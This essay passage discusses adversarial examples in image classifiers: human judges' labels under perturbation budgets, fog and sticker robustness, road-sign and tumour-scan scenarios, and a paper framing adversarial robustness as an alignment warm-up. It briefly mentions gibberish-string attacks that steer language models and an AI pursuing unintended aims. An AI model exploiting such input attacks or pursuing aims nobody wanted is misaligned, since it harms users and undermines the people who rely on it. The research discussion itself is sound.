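Tramèr and colleagues tested whether altering handwritten digits changed the labels given by 40 human judges. Their automatic method changed the label for 21% of digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand at 0.4, the judges gave 88% of them a new label. For photographs, they cite a change of 16/255 that can make a cat look like a shower curtain print. Other researchers have tried to train CIFAR-10 models to ignore changes of 32/255. Even at the standard 8/255, attacks can change what people see. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that this also happens during training, so that some of the "human prior" consists of wrong labels.

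Tramèr and colleagues added another prior, that small rotations and shifts of a digit don't matter. Adversarially trained networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits when they also learned this prior, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

Image changes that exceed the usual perturbation budgets are as much of a problem as those within them. People can read pictures through fog, low contrast and blur, which alter pixels by far more than these budgets allow. Hendrycks and Gilmer argued that researchers should study all the ways models are fragile, because small-norm attacks have little to do with security or real conditions. In one of their examples, adversarial training reduced accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. In their view, an adversarially trained network has replaced one set of superficial patterns with another.

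Engstrom and colleagues agreed that norm-bounded changes are a very small subset of those a model should withstand. They replied that their paper was about human alignment, and that other kinds of useful but incomprehensible features would support its thesis. This is a good defence of the claim that ordinary networks use features people can't see, but not of small-norm training as the remedy. A prior that covers only a small subset of the changes people disregard doesn't ensure that a model will disregard the others.

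### A street-sign classifier

A model could resemble people by giving the same answers, ignoring the same changes or relying on the same features. Suppose a program reads road signs in a car whose driver is supposed to take over when the program fails. A stop sign is whatever road users recognise as one, so the labels are entirely human categories. The program should therefore give the same answers as an attentive driver, but it should not copy a driver's misreading of a distant sign.

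The pattern of a model's errors matters too, and human-like errors can be preferable when someone is there to anticipate them. Suppose two programs each read 10,000 road signs. The first misreads 100, of which 90 are in fog, snow or glare. The second misreads 50, scattered over clear days for no visible reason. A driver who takes over in bad weather faces 10 errors from the first program and 50 from the second. Without a driver, the second program is better because it makes fewer errors overall.

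The program also needs to ignore the changes that a driver ignores, and standard adversarial training teaches it to ignore only a few of them. A sticker lies outside a small ℓ∞ ball because it changes a few pixels by a large amount, while fog changes nearly all the pixels. The program must also stay sensitive to small changes that alter a sign's meaning, such as the few strokes that turn a 30 limit into an 80. Training it on stickers, dirt, fog and near-identical signs with different meanings would give it a more useful human prior than training with a larger ε.

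Relying on the same features as people is less important in itself. If the program gave the right answer under every condition, the features it used would hardly matter to the driver. But nobody can test every condition, and a program that relies on the shape and the numeral is more likely to handle untested conditions than one that relies on the texture of the paint. Evidence about which features it uses helps engineers decide how far to trust it beyond the tests.

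### A medical classifier

Suppose a program predicts from a scan whether a tumour is malignant, and its training labels come from laboratory tests on tissue rather than from anyone's reading of the scan. A faint pattern that predicts the laboratory result is evidence about the disease even if no radiologist has noticed it, and a program trained to agree with radiologists would learn to repeat their mistakes. If radiologists had supplied the labels, we could at best expect the program to reproduce their judgement.

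Visible patterns can mislead a model as well as invisible ones. Mądry cites networks that detected where an X-ray had been taken and adjusted their predictions to match, and a program that was more likely to call a tumour malignant if a ruler appeared in the picture. People see the ruler easily, and erasing it would take a far larger change to the image than adversarial training usually allows. The ruler is therefore a robust feature, and adversarial training does not teach the network to ignore it. The same training may well stop the network from using a faint sign of disease.

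In medical imaging, a model should rely on features that still predict the disease in other hospitals, with different equipment and measurement habits. Data from those hospitals can show whether a feature does, which human perception can't. Doctors do know that rulers and scanners have nothing to do with tumours, and training should use that knowledge. But this is a prior about medicine, and training a model to resist small perturbations within a norm ball does not supply it.

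*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* lists medical imaging among the uses that require human-like interpretation. Human-like interpretation suits a program whose findings a radiologist has to confirm by eye. For a program meant to find what radiologists miss, a faithful account of its own reasons is more useful than the reasons a person would give. Such an account can still be readable. The fine detail that looks grey in filtered photographs, for example, becomes conspicuous once someone rescales its contrast. Amplifying an unfamiliar pattern in this way would let a scientist investigate it, whereas training the model to ignore the pattern would prevent the discovery.

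### A warm-up for aligning AI with human intentions?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend.

1. A classifier can be accurate on photographs and still confidently accept an enormous number of images that no person would put in the category.
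2. An AI system that is meant to follow human intentions also has to behave well over an enormous space of possible inputs, of text as well as images.
3. More than a decade of research has not solved the problem for perception, where the task is simple.
4. Aligning behaviour with intentions may therefore be even harder.

They expect a similar problem in language models, where many gibberish strings probably make any given next word likely. They cite an attack on these models that used such strings.

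Both problems involve a gap between a written objective and its purpose. The provably robust digit classifier met its specification, but the specification was based on the original labels rather than on what people saw. Training any AI system on a measurable stand-in for what people want carries the same risk, and a stronger guarantee about the stand-in does not reduce it.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. Perception has a clear standard, since every judge gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits. People disagree about values far more than about digits, and they often can't tell at a glance whether an action serves their intentions, especially if its effects appear later. Research on adversarial examples offers little guidance on whose judgement should count or how to supervise work that people can't easily check.

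A classifier's hidden weaknesses usually cause harm only when an attacker or an unlucky input exposes them, whereas an AI system with the wrong aims could do harm on ordinary inputs, even without an attacker. However, an assistant can ask what a user meant, while a standard image classifier has to choose one of its categories.

A model can serve people's intentions without seeing as they do. A doctor may want an assistant that detects patterns doctors overlook. If the system reports those patterns accurately and leaves the decision to the doctor, it serves the doctor's intentions even though it sees differently. A system that sees exactly as people do could still pursue an aim that nobody wanted.

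Working on adversarial examples is useful practice for one part of alignment, getting models to behave well on inputs that nobody thought to test. Salvatore and colleagues hope that ideas for solving one problem will help solve the other, but they did not test this.
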